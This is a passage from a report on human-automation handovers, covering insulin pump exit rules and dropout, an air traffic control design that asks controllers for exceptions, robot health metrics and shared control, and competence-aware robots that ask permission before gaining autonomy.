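*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) describes the first large test of living with these rules, which took place in ordinary clinics. The study enrolled 84 people who began using the 670G between May 2017 and May 2018. Five never returned, which left 79 people aged 9 to 61. Of the 68 with data from the first week, 67 started automatic mode.

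By three months, at least 22 of the 79 (28%) had stopped using automatic mode. The number rose to 27 at six months and 28 at nine, then fell to 26 at twelve, so most of those who stopped did so early, and a few may have gone back to it. Of the 26 who had stopped at twelve months, 16 cited sensor problems, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared hypoglycaemia, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

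"Sensor problems" is too broad a category to show how many people left because of the exits themselves, but Lal and colleagues concluded that alarms and calibration were a major concern for patients. *Real-world, patient-reported and clinic data from individuals with type 1 diabetes* surveyed 670G users over a year. More than half reported that alarms had disturbed their sleep, and 40% disliked the frequent exits.

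Younger users had more difficulty. Cari Berget, a nurse at the Barbara Davis Center for Diabetes, and her colleagues followed children and young adults for six months. According to the charity Diabetes Research Connection, use of automatic mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% in the sixth, and 28 participants stopped using the system. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that 30% stopped, which Berget attributed to the "perceived high workload".

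The 51.2% is probably the average share of time spent in automatic mode. Healio also describes it as the share of young people still using that mode, but only 30% had stopped. If the average counts those who stopped as zero, the rest were still in automatic mode about 73% of the time. Most of the decline would then come from people stopping rather than from everyone using the system slightly less.

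An Australian clinic saw a similar pattern. Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, reviewed the records of 71 children. The children's time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six, and ten of them stopped.

These figures leave out people who never started using automated dosing. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, cites a demographically diverse group of adults in which 31% of those with an automated system never turned on the automatic feature.

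A hospital in Qatar had very different results with the same pump. Its staff used a ten-day programme to train children and adolescents who had previously used injections. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* reports that exits fell from 8.4 to 4.2 a week and that nobody dropped out in three months. After a year there were still no dropouts, and use of automatic mode was 85.6% (Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues, 2020, *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*). The families may have been unusually motivated, since they had agreed to take part in a study (79% of those eligible did). Even so, the result shows that the 670G's exit rules do not make a high dropout rate inevitable. But at 4.2 exits a week, these children and their parents still dealt with about 220 a year.

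### The benefit for those who continued

The trial that led to the 670G's approval compared two weeks without automatic mode to three months with it, in 94 adults and 30 adolescents. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, time in range rose by 5.0 percentage points in adults and 6.8 in adolescents, or about 1.2 and 1.7 hours a day. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.5 points in adults and 0.6 in adolescents. Time below range also fell, by 43 minutes a day in adults and 22 in adolescents.

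The trial had no control group. Its participants used automatic mode for a median of 88.0% of the time among adults and 75.8% among adolescents, which is more than many patients did later. People who use automatic mode half as much are unlikely to gain as much from it.

In Lal's clinics, patients who used automatic mode more had lower HbA1c at every visit. A study of 276 users, reported by the medical news site the limbic, found the same pattern across age groups. Adults aged 60 and over were in automatic mode 85% of the time, and their glucose was in range 74% of the time. People under 18 were in automatic mode 71% of the time, and their glucose was in range 61% of the time.

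Automation probably explains only part of this relationship. High glucose can itself end automatic mode, so poor control also reduces use. People who calibrate on time may also be more careful about meals. The psychological review reports that people who start with a high HbA1c tend to use automatic mode less, although they have more to gain from it. The exit rules may contribute, because people whose glucose is hard to control will reach the dosing limits and set off the high-glucose alarm more often. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, because the pump returns dosing to the user when it is hardest.

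### Fewer exits with a new algorithm

Medtronic stopped selling the 670G in 2021. Its replacement, the 770G, had newer pump hardware but the same dosing algorithm. The 780G has a different algorithm, which Medtronic designed partly to reduce exits. It can give automatic correction boluses as often as every five minutes, and it detects likely meals so that it can correct more strongly when appropriate.

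*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which 157 people aged 14 to 75 used this algorithm for about three months. The algorithm ran on a 670G pump with the same type of sensor, so any improvement over the 670G came from the software. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode and had 1.2 exits a week, which the news site MDedge reported was significantly fewer than with the 670G. About a quarter of the exits, or roughly one every three weeks, happened between midnight and 6 a.m.

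The most common remaining causes of exits were the user switching automatic mode off (0.3 exits a week), a missed calibration (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2). Exits caused by high glucose or dosing limits, which could happen every day under the old rules, were no longer among the top three. A sensor that needs no calibration would eliminate exits caused by missed calibrations, and exits that the user chooses may not need fixing.

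Many of the participants had used automated dosing before, all had at least six months' experience with a pump, and several of the researchers worked for Medtronic. The FLAIR trial provides a fairer comparison, because the same 113 adolescents and young adults used both algorithms for 12 weeks each. Carlson and colleagues summarise its results:

| Measure | 670G | Newer algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c (7.9% at the start) | 7.6% | 7.4% |
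| Time in range, whole day (57% at the start) | 63% | 67% |
| Time in range, night | 70% | 74% |
| Participants who met targets for both time in range and time below 54 mg/dL | 21% | 30% |

The newer algorithm also produced fewer alerts, according to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*, and time in hypoglycaemia was similar.

People seem to stay with the newer system, though the evidence is weaker. In *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents*, none of 83 young users of the 780G dropped out. They spent 95.7% of the time in automatic mode at three months and 92.9% at six. The difference from Berget's group is large, but the clinics, training and families also differed. *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026) followed 80 children and adolescents on another type of pump, and four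 stopped using it within six months, mainly because they had trouble accepting the device. Dropout can therefore be low with more than one design, at least over six months.

### Better capability or looser thresholds

A manufacturer can reduce the number of weekly exits by making the pump able to handle more situations, or by letting it continue for longer in situations it handles no better than before. Only the first is an enhancement as defined here.

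If Medtronic had simply extended the permitted time at the maximum dose from four hours to eight, the user in the earlier example would have slept until morning. But if the sensor was reading too high, the pump could have delivered too much insulin for another four hours before anyone checked.

The 780G's automatic corrections make it more capable. In Carlson's trial, they supplied 22% of all bolus insulin and 66% of the bolus insulin given between midnight and 6 a.m., when users would otherwise have had to wake up to dose. Time in range improved in both trials without more time in hypoglycaemia, which is hard to achieve by relaxing thresholds alone. Medtronic may also have relaxed some thresholds, and neither trial shows how much each change contributed.

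A threshold that is too loose might not show up in average glucose figures, because the harm it causes would be rare. Carlson and colleagues recorded no severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis in 14,134 days of use (38.7 person-years). When a study records no events, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the time observed (at 95% confidence), which here is one event of each kind every 13 person-years. That rate would be a serious problem for a device that people wear for decades.

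A more direct test would apply the 670G's exit rules to data from the newer pump. Wherever the 670G would have handed dosing back to the user, researchers could check whether the newer pump's sensor was accurate and whether glucose returned to range without help. If both were usually true, the handover had become unnecessary; otherwise, the designers had stopped alerting users to a problem that remained.

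### When justified handovers add up

Each of the 670G's triggers has a good reason. A pump should not keep dosing from a doubtful sensor, and a finger-prick takes a minute or two. But the wearer has to deal with all the triggers together, on top of meals, calibrations and sensor changes, and can end the burden by switching automatic mode off. Alarms can also lead people to give up a device that doesn't automate dosing. In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring on HbA1c*, 25 children gave up their glucose sensors over two years, seven of them because of too many alarms.

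The alert calculation for cars allowed for drivers who respond less to later alerts. A pump user who gives up loses all the benefits of automation, so the designer needs to count that loss too. Let s be the benefit of one trigger to each person who keeps using the system, B the benefit of automation as a whole, and q the share of users whom the trigger causes to stop. The trigger is worth having only if

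s(1 − q) > qB, which is the same as q < s / (s + B)

If automation is worth 50 times as much as the trigger, the trigger is worth having only if it makes fewer than 1 user in 51, or about 2%, give up automation. A trigger that makes nobody give up when tested alone may make the workload intolerable when added to five others, so q has to be measured in trials with every trigger active.

This suggests limiting the total number of handovers a week and reserving them for the cases where they prevent the most harm. A pump that has been near its maximum dose all evening could also request a finger-prick at bedtime, before the four hours are up, to spare its user an alert at 3 a.m. Some of these early requests would be unnecessary, but the user would still be awake.

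Clinics can also intervene before a person stops using automatic mode. Forlenza, Vigers and colleagues used data from 85 people on the 670G to build models that predict who will still be using automatic mode successfully after a year, based on their first one to three months. The psychological review also suggests watching early use and exits for signs of difficulty. In Lal's group, most of those who stopped did so by the third month, so a clinic that waits for the first quarterly appointment may be too late.

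## Air traffic control and remote robots: asking for help before the limit is reached

The 670G insulin pump sends an alert when it reaches a limit, even if its user is asleep. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, describes an air traffic control system that would predict when it will reach its limit and alert the controller beforehand, at a moment when the controller has time to respond. They published the design in a journal in 2022 under the name *Reduced autonomy workspace (RAW)*.

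Their paper describes an imaginary control room, because today's systems do much less on their own. There, the system keeps aircraft apart and carries out the controller's plans. The controller sets goals, plans further ahead and coordinates with the controllers of neighbouring sectors (blocks of airspace).

### A shorter route near the sector border

Two aircraft, SAS123 and KLM456, are flying at the same altitude on crossing routes. If nobody acts, they will pass closer together than the required minimum of 5 nautical miles (9.3 km). The system has already ruled out changes of speed and altitude. The most efficient solution is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right, but this would take it too close to the next sector. Aircraft must typically stay at least 2.5 nautical miles from a sector border, so that two aircraft on opposite sides of it are at least 5 nautical miles apart. A left turn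 would satisfy the rule but make SAS123 fly farther.

A human controller might call the neighbouring controller and ask for an exception. The system calculates that an exception would probably cause no problem, but it has no authority to arrange one and no way to contact the neighbour. It has reached the limit of its authority, although its ability is unchanged. Nylin and colleagues use "degradation" more broadly than this report does, to mean any point at which the system cannot continue alone. Their other examples include inconsistent incoming data, which would reduce the system's capability.

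The system could present the problem to the controller in either of two ways:

| Question | What the controller has to do |
|---|---|
| Should SAS123 turn left or right to avoid KLM456? | Study the radar picture, work out the effect of each turn, perhaps look for alternatives, compare them with the goals and choose |
| May SAS123 fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to sector X than the rule allows, given that the system has detected no conflicting traffic there? | Decide whether to ask the neighbouring controller for an exception |

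Nylin and colleagues prefer the request for an exception because it matches the controller's role. They divide control work into six levels, from framing the whole situation down to the physical positions of aircraft. The controller in their scenario works mainly with goals and trade-offs, near the top, while the system works on plans and their execution, near the bottom. The left-or-right question makes the controller work at the system's level. When the system requests an exception instead, it translates the choice of route into a question at the controller's level, then turns the answer back into a route, going right if the controller has obtained permission and left if not.

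The exception to the 2.5-mile rule would bring SAS123 within 0.8 nautical miles of the border. An aircraft in sector X that kept to the rule could then be only 3.3 miles away, so the neighbouring controller has to agree. That controller also checks the system's finding that there is no conflicting traffic. However, the suggested wording leaves out how much distance the right turn would save, which a controller needs to know to judge whether the call is worth making.

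### Choosing when to ask

The system works backwards from the last point at which SAS123 can start its turn. Suppose it needs a reply by 10:09 to make the turn in time. If the designers have set the minimum thinking time at two minutes, the system must ask by 10:07. The controller can adjust the earliest time for asking, which might be 10:01. These times are illustrative because the paper gives no durations.

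The system chooses when to ask, between 10:01 and 10:07, based on the controller's workload, which it estimates from eye tracking and from how the controller is using the equipment. If the controller is busy until 10:04, the system asks then, and the controller has five minutes to answer. If the controller is still busy at 10:07, the system turns SAS123 left without asking.

Asking earlier would give the controller more time, but questions could pile up, and some would concern conflicts that never develop. Needless alerts in cars have the same drawback. Liang and colleagues proposed an adaptive time budget for cars, which varies how much time the driver gets. Nylin and colleagues keep the minimum time fixed, so that controllers know what to expect, and vary only when the system asks. They also fix the level of the wording in advance, because they see no way to detect in real time that a controller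 has switched to working at a different level.

The wording of the request also affects its timing. If a controller has to reconstruct the traffic situation before answering, it is hard to predict how long the answer will take, so the system may ask too late.

### What the design leaves out

If the controller never replies, SAS123 flies some extra miles but stays safely separated from other aircraft. Nylin and colleagues limit the design to cases like this and leave safety-critical situations to alarms and back-up systems. A level 3 car's fallback is less convenient, because the car stops on or beside a motorway.

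The researchers' evidence is one scenario, which they played in a real-time simulator. They scripted the solutions, so the aircraft flew as if an automated system had instructed them, and used the playback to work out the sequence of events. They report no trial with controllers. Linköping University says Nylin's research involves controllers and uses simple prototypes and workshops, but that doesn't show whether controllers answer a request for an exception faster or better than a left-or-right question. A simulator study could test this fairly easily, along with the workload estimate on which the whole timing scheme depends.

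Controllers in *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety* (Svensson, Forsell and Lundberg, 2021) expected automation to improve safety as long as it worked, but feared losing their skills and being left to monitor a system and take over when it failed. The design removes the need to monitor the system for approaching limits. It does less to preserve skills, because a controller who only grants exceptions gets little practice in separating aircraft.

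Nylin and colleagues suggest that the number of questions the system asks could indicate how well it is working. If it needs help in a sector ten times an hour instead of twice, there may be a problem that no single question reveals. Robotics researchers have tried to measure such problems directly.

### Vital signs for a robot

A remotely operated robot in a damaged nuclear plant can get stuck, lose track of its position or receive poor sensor data, while its operator may be supervising several robots. In *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022) borrow from hospitals, where staff use vital signs such as pulse and temperature to decide which patients need attention first. From each "robot vital", they calculate a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning its performance has degraded enough to make poor work or a breakdown likely.

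They chose five vitals for a wheeled robot called the Husky. The percentages below follow from their formulas:

| Vital | Sign of trouble | Probability of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | The robot stands still or moves away | 6% when movement resembles normal progress (a score of 0.3), 71% when it does not (−0.3) |
| Vertical jerk | Jolts from uneven ground | Low on smooth ground, high when a jolt could topple the robot |
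| Position error | Estimates of position from the wheels and from other sources drift apart | Rises by 20 percentage points a second, to 100% after 5 seconds |
| Speed | Almost zero, or above the maximum of 1 metre per second | 50% after 2.5 seconds, 90% after 4 |
| Laser scanner noise | Random variation in the distance readings | 18% at a noise variance of 0.7, 88% at 1.4 |

The researchers set these thresholds from preliminary experiments, and another robot would need its own. For example, a smaller, lighter robot might topple from a weaker jolt.

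Robot health combines the five probabilities into one number. In the simplest version, all the vitals count equally. Health is the negative of information entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is low in normal operation and rises as the robot's performance degrades. Health therefore falls as performance gets worse. Ramesh and colleagues tested the measures in simulation and on a real robot that drove itself throughout, and concluded that the measures can estimate degradation while a robot is working.

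Giving all vitals equal weight can hide a single serious fault. Suppose a robot has been spinning its wheels in mud for four seconds. Its probabilities might be 71% for progress, 80% for position error, 90% for speed, almost zero for jerk and 18% for scanner noise, an average of 52%. If another robot is driving normally but its scanner noise has risen to 1.4, the probability for that vital is 88% but the average is only about 19%, even though the robot may be about to hit something. An operator would therefore need to see the worst vital as well as the average. Ramesh and colleagues leave comparing ways to combine the vitals to later work.

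The vitals also show trouble only after it has begun. A robot has to be stuck for a few seconds before its speed and position error show it. A request for help based on these vitals therefore comes after the limit is reached, and an earlier request would require a prediction.

### Shifting control by degrees

Braun, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots*, added that prediction. In their design, the operator and the robot's own controller both send commands for speed and turning, and software blends them:

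command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × operator's command

The robot drives itself at α = 1, and the operator drives at α = 0. Every quarter of a second, a regulator predicts the robot's health over the next five seconds for different values of α and applies the best one. The researchers built an all-or-nothing version, which allows only 0 and 1, and a gradual version, which allows any value in between.

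They tested both in a simulation, sending a robot through six way-points to a goal. In some areas they restricted the commands that the robot's controller or the operator could give:

| Situation | Robot's range of commands | Operator's range of commands | All-or-nothing version | Gradual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground at the start and end | Normal | Normal | Robot | Robot |
| Severe scanner noise | 20% | Normal | Operator | Slightly more operator |
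| Distracted operator, milder noise | 60% | 20% | Robot | Mostly robot |
| Unexplained fault in the robot's controller | 20% | Normal | Operator | Slightly more operator |
| Uneven ground that the robot's controller does not know about | Normal | Normal | Switches between them | Uses the whole range |

Both versions reached the goal and avoided the uneven ground. Predicted health was better than when either the operator or the robot kept control throughout, and at times the gradual version did better than either extreme.

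This evidence has three weaknesses. The operator was a computer model, so the test could not show whether a person would understand the changes. The regulator predicted behaviour with the same kinds of model that generated it in the simulation, and it had information about the uneven ground in advance, so its predictions were probably better than they would be in the field. Finally, the regulator maximises predicted health, so a high score on that measure doesn't prove that the robot did its job better.

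Blending can also make good commands worse by mixing them with bad ones. If scanner noise limits the robot's controller to 20% of normal speed and the operator can command 100%, an equal blend gives 60%, which is slower than the operator alone. Braun and colleagues show mathematically that if health changes linearly with α, the best α always gives one party full control. Sharing is better only when the relationship is curved, for example because extra speed stops improving the health score once the robot is making good progress.

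The communication link can also degrade. Northwestern University's *Dynamic Allocation of Autonomy* project, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, found that estimates of an operator's intent are less accurate over a limited link, and that the estimation method can affect when control shifts. A regulator that treats delayed or incomplete commands as the operator's true intent may therefore shift control at the wrong moment. The project also found that people differ in how they prefer to share control, and that their preferences are fairly predictable.

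### Shared steering in a car with a fault

In *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021), the control software predicts the car's path half a second ahead and calculates two risks between 0 and 1, one for leaving the safe part of the road and one for hitting another vehicle. As either risk rises, the software lowers the automation's maximum share of the steering and acceleration, and the driver supplies the rest.

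The researchers simulated two faults. In the first, the steering command of a car travelling at 54 km/h drifted over one second until it was wrong by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees at the front wheels). In the second, the car accelerated by 3 metres per second squared more than intended on a bend. The car stayed on course in both cases, and in the second its speed varied only slightly.

These results depend heavily on the simulated driver. The researchers based the driver model on five people who each made 20 lane changes in a driving simulator. In the steering test, the model responded with a lag of 0.2 seconds, whereas the average takeover time in the 129 studies described earlier was 2.72 seconds, so the result applies to a driver who is already watching the road and steering, as at level 2. A level 3 driver reading a newspaper could not compensate for a steering fault that develops in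 one second.

The method also works only if the software has the correct command, because it replaces the faulty command with a reduced version of the correct one. It can therefore handle a fault in the steering actuator, but not a camera that has mistaken the edge of the road for a lane marking. Huang and colleagues exclude complete failures, such as a loss of power, which still require an immediate handover.

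### When both parties think they are in control

A robot and its operator can also pursue different goals without the operator noticing. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, created such a conflict in an experiment where fourteen people manually steered a ground robot to identify targets. While they were concentrating on this, the experimenters simulated a failing battery, and the robot began to return to base. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode display blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and "Return to base" appeared in green.

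Ten of the fourteen kept trying to identify the target. The other four understood the conflict after 6 to 35 seconds. Eye tracking showed that all four had looked at the battery icon and at least one of the other two signals. Two of those who failed had looked at both the new mode and "Return to base" but not at the battery, so they had seen what the robot was doing but not why. This is some evidence that explaining the cause helps, though people who looked at more signals may also have been more alert.

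Mercier and colleagues designed a controller for such conflicts. It treats the steering, the battery and even a safe distance from obstacles as resources, and gives each party up to three rights over each of them:

- access, the right to use the resource when it is free
- pre-emption, the right to take it from the other party
- a guarantee that the other party cannot take it back

If either party can take control from the other and neither is guaranteed to keep it, they may take it from each other repeatedly. On Air France flight 447, one co-pilot took priority for his side-stick and the other took it back almost immediately.

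The controller detects a conflict when both parties claim a resource they cannot share, or when a resource in use disappears. It first looks for a new plan that keeps everyone's rights unchanged. If it finds none, it may change the rights, and as a last resort it gives up a goal. For example, if an operator steers too close to an obstacle, the robot may temporarily gain the right to take over the steering.

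In a second experiment with 12 people, the controller was meant to change the operator's behaviour. For four seconds, it replaced the video the operator was concentrating on with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Ten people gave back control immediately. One took 26 seconds, and another still had not done so after 50 seconds. Both said they had understood the message but thought the battery would last a little longer.

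The improvement is large, but the two experiments used different people, and the message changed two things at once by interrupting the task and stating the cause. Removing the picture would be dangerous if the operator still had to steer round obstacles, so the robot has to take over the steering before removing it. The two people who delayed disagreed with the robot, and a clearer message would not have settled that, so somebody has to decide beforehand whose judgement about the battery prevails.

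### Gradual or all-at-once transfer

Gradual transfer avoids a sudden change in the robot's movement and keeps the operator involved. Whether it can work at all depends partly on whether the two parties' abilities add up. Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, give a way to check. A Capability Delta is the gap between what a task needs and what the team can do:

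Capability Delta = requirement − team's capability

They rate both on a 0-to-5 scale from a German method for matching people with disabilities to jobs. Suppose lifting a part requires a rating of 4 and the worker can contribute 2. A robot that contributes 2 makes up the difference, because lifting forces add up. Reach does not add up in this way, so if the part lies at a distance rated 4 and the worker can reach only 3, a robot with a reach of 1 does not help. The robot needs a reach of 4, even though it does only a small part of the work.

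Mandischer and colleagues believe that most capabilities, like reaching, do not add up when two parties combine them. Steering forces do add up, so a car can hand over steering gradually. Noticing a stopped car does not, because a driver and a car that each have half a chance of seeing it cannot be relied on to see it together. Either the driver or the car must therefore be fully able to watch the road at every moment.

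The researchers tested their ideas with one paraplegic worker and a robot arm that people openly controlled. He could fetch a part only by stretching far forward and propping himself on his other arm. When the robot brought the part within easy reach, his posture improved, but he disliked the help because it made the task too easy. He welcomed help with placing screws, which a disability in his fingers made very difficult. One person's reaction is weak evidence, but it suggests that a system should help only where the operator's ability falls short, even if it could do more.

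Gradual transfer makes it less clear who is responsible. If a robot hits a wall at α = 0.6, neither party chose the command that caused the collision. Because α can change every quarter of a second, or up to 240 times a minute, the same push on the joystick could move the robot differently each time. All-or-nothing transfer can also change control that often, but one party is in control at any instant, and a display can show which.

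Mandischer and colleagues expect the automated partner to decide how to divide control in most such teams, and they leave open what this means for human responsibility. Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, an operator who cannot influence the division of control, α, should not be held responsible for the results of the blended control.

However, physical control and responsibility can shift at different speeds. The UN rule for automated cars lets steering support fade gradually after the driver has taken over. A remote robot could likewise announce the exact moment the operator becomes responsible, let the operator override it from then on, and reduce its own commands over the next few seconds.

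## Robots that learn their own competence and ask permission to do more

A robot's permission to work alone usually changes as people find out what it does well, which is slower than in software that blends the robot's commands with its operator's and can shift control several times a second. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns from its supervisor's reactions where it can do more by itself, then asks permission to do so.

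Zilberstein, one of the designers, had already set out the general problem in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015). The paper uses "semi-autonomous" for systems that can work alone under some conditions but may need human help to finish a task. A Roomba vacuum cleaner is semi-autonomous because it cannot climb stairs, but its plans don't include the person who could carry it up. Zilberstein suggests that it could text its owner "please move me to floor 2" and treat the owner's help as a step in the plan. A competence-aware system also includes human help in its plans. For each action, it chooses both what to do and how closely a person should be involved.

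### Four levels of autonomy

The main example is a robot that delivers packages on a university campus, where it has to cross roads and get through doors. It can perform each action at one of four levels of autonomy, and the level affects where the robot is likely to end up.

In the table, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the robot from situation s to situation s′ when the robot performs the action itself. τ(s, a, s′) is the same probability when the human takes over. λ is the robot's forecast of how the human will respond, and the bracket [s = s′] equals 1 if the situation has not changed and 0 if it has.

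| Level | What the human does | Probability of reaching s′ |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | τ(s, a, s′) |
| Verified | Approves or refuses before the robot acts | λ(approval) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(refusal) × [s = s′] |
| Supervised | Watches, and overrides the robot if necessary | λ(no override) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′) |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | T(s, a, s′) |

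Suppose the robot can open a certain kind of door 90% of the time, its human operator can always open it, and the operator accepts 80% of the robot's attempts. At the verified level, the robot has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of getting through in one step, and otherwise it stays outside. At the supervised level, the chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 92%, because the operator opens the door after overriding the robot.

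The robot learns λ from experience. A separate autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each situation. Designers can make the profile strict where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians, and looser elsewhere. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, distinguish permanent limits, such as a law against automated driving in school zones, from tentative ones that the human may relax as the robot gains experience. The robot must stay within a limit even if it has no information about the reason for it, so people can set limits to guard against dangers its sensors cannot detect, such as black ice.

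Within these limits, the robot looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, which includes the human's effort. It may take a longer route round a car park to avoid a crossing where it would need help.

Basich and colleagues define competence as the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the robot had the exact probability of each human response. Competence therefore depends on the human as well as on the robot's capability. For example, a robot that can open heavy doors has low competence at that task if its supervisor thinks it can't and always refuses permission.

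### The cost of approval and of supervision

A small example shows how the forecast determines the level. It simplifies the paper, which plans whole journeys and lets the robot try something else after a refusal, and the costs are invented. Requesting approval costs 3, supervision costs 1 and the action itself costs 1. If the human refuses a request, somebody does the work by hand at a cost of 5. If the human overrides the robot partway through, the interruption costs 20 instead of the action's 1. Let q be the chance that the human rejects the action, whether by refusing it or by overriding it. The expected costs are

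verified: 3 + (1 − q) × 1 + q × 5 = 4 + 4q

supervised: 1 + (1 − q) × 1 + q × 20 = 2 + 19q

| Chance of rejection (q) | Verified | Supervised | Cheaper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.20 | 2.95 | Supervised |
| 13.3% | 4.53 | 4.53 | Equal |
| 25% | 5.00 | 6.75 | Verified |

A robot should act under supervision without asking first if the human seldom rejects its actions, and should request approval before acting if it often makes mistakes.

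The robot has to estimate q, the probability that the human rejects an action, and an estimate based on a few responses can be wrong. A human who would reject a quarter of the robot's actions has about a 24% chance of rejecting at most one of the first ten. The robot would then estimate q at 10% or less and choose supervision, at an average cost of 6.75 per action instead of 5.00.

Whether approval or supervision has the lower expected cost also depends on what happens after a refusal. In one of their simulations, Basich and colleagues set the human's cost at 2 for an approval request, 1 for supervision and 10 for manual driving, and added 3 for a refusal and 10 for an override. If the human refuses or overrides with probability q, then, excluding the cost of the action itself, approval costs 2 + 3q and supervision costs 1 + 10q, which are equal when q is about 14%. If every refusal led to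 manual driving, approval would cost 2 + 13q, which is more than supervision at any q.

In the example, working unsupervised would have a cost of only 1, less than either alternative. A robot that cannot detect a danger leaves it out of its costs, so it would always choose to work unsupervised. The autonomy profile has to prevent this.

### Gated exploration

A robot that has only requested approval has no data on how often the human would override it under supervision, so it must try supervision to find out. Basich and colleagues use gated exploration, in which the robot must get the human's permission before it tries a level that its profile does not yet allow. Learning algorithms often explore by trying options at random, which could be dangerous on a road. With gated exploration, the robot considers only levels next to those already allowed, and it is more likely to propose those with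 a lower expected penalty.

For example, a self-driving car may at first need approval or supervision to overtake a parked truck. It then learns that its driver hardly ever overrides it in daylight, with clear visibility and sparse traffic, and requests permission to overtake unsupervised in those conditions. If the driver agrees, the car's profile is updated to allow unsupervised overtaking in those conditions only. In Flemisch and colleagues' terms, this is a discretionary transition. The car's authority increases because it has evidence of an ability it may have had all along.

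A takeover request is urgent, but the driver can consider a request for more autonomy after the journey. Careful thought is worthwhile because one answer covers many future actions. A useful request would include how often the car had performed the manoeuvre and how often the driver had intervened.

The 2022 paper proves that if the initial profile contains no level the human would refuse, gated exploration never adds one. This is true almost by definition, since every addition requires the human's consent. That requirement prevents the robot from giving itself more autonomy without permission, but it does not protect against a human who agrees too readily.

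### Delivery and driving experiments

Basich and colleagues first tested the system on a simulated campus. The crossings had no traffic, light traffic or heavy traffic, and some had better visibility than others, which the robot's model did not include. Doors were blue, green or red, and the meaning of the colours varied between buildings. At crossings and doors the robot could initially only request approval or leave the action to a human, but elsewhere it could work unsupervised. In one experiment it made the same delivery again and again:

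| Delivery | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The figures are shares of the robot's actions. The robot moved from seeking human approval to acting under supervision, and then to working alone. By the end, it left one action in eight to a human and did the rest by itself.

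The researchers measured success by level-optimality, the share of situations in which the robot uses the level it would choose if it knew the human's response probabilities. After 150 deliveries and about 275 responses from the simulated human, this was almost 100% for situations the robot could still meet on its route and about 90% for the whole campus. In a second experiment with random destinations, level-optimality for the whole campus reached about 95% after 150 deliveries and almost 100% after 450, by which point the robot had received about 375 responses. Most of the responses came early, and all came when the robot needed help anyway.

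In the driving experiment, a car was stuck behind an obstacle on a road with one lane in each direction and had to enter the oncoming lane to pass. At first it needed approval to enter, but once in that lane it could not safely stop and wait for an answer, so it relied on a supervisor to override it. The car reached almost 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 responses, most of them in the first 20 attempts, and eventually passed the obstacle without any supervision.

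In about 10% of situations, the car still had too little experience to learn the right level. It rarely encountered these situations, and an average over situations does not show how much harm a wrong choice in them would do. Level-optimality also does not measure how often the packages arrived or the car crashed.

All the humans in these experiments were simulated. The navigation task in the 2022 paper used a map of Amherst, Massachusetts, and four of these humans. Three gave the correct response 80%, 90% and 100% of the time respectively, and the fourth started at 60% and improved with each journey. The system reached 100% level-optimality with all four in the situations it could meet, but the 80% human had to give about twice as many responses as the more consistent ones. The car also learned to avoid the town centre and the university campus, where it would have needed more help.

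### Responses that look inconsistent

A supervisor may respond consistently to a feature that the robot's model leaves out. Suppose a robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and its model does not distinguish the two. A supervisor who correctly approves only the push doors will seem to answer at random. The robot will then keep requesting help at every door, including those it could open alone.

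*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes how a system can find features that its model is missing. The system looks for situations that it has met at least 30 times but in which it still cannot confidently predict the person's response. It then searches the sensor data its model does not use for the feature most closely correlated with the responses. It trains a new forecast with that feature on three quarters of its records, tests it on the rest, and keeps the feature if the forecast improves enough. For example, if people approved half of a robot's requests to open doors and refused the rest, the robot may find that all the approvals were for light doors and all the refusals were for heavy ones.

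In a simulated campus where 5% of responses were random, the improved system reached nearly 100% level-optimality on random deliveries, while the original gained only a few percentage points. The researchers deliberately made irrelevant features misleading. In one building, for instance, door colour matched door size exactly. The system still added only the features the human was using. On a fixed route, however, it never learned that visibility mattered at crossings, because it used only one crossing and had no others to compare it with.

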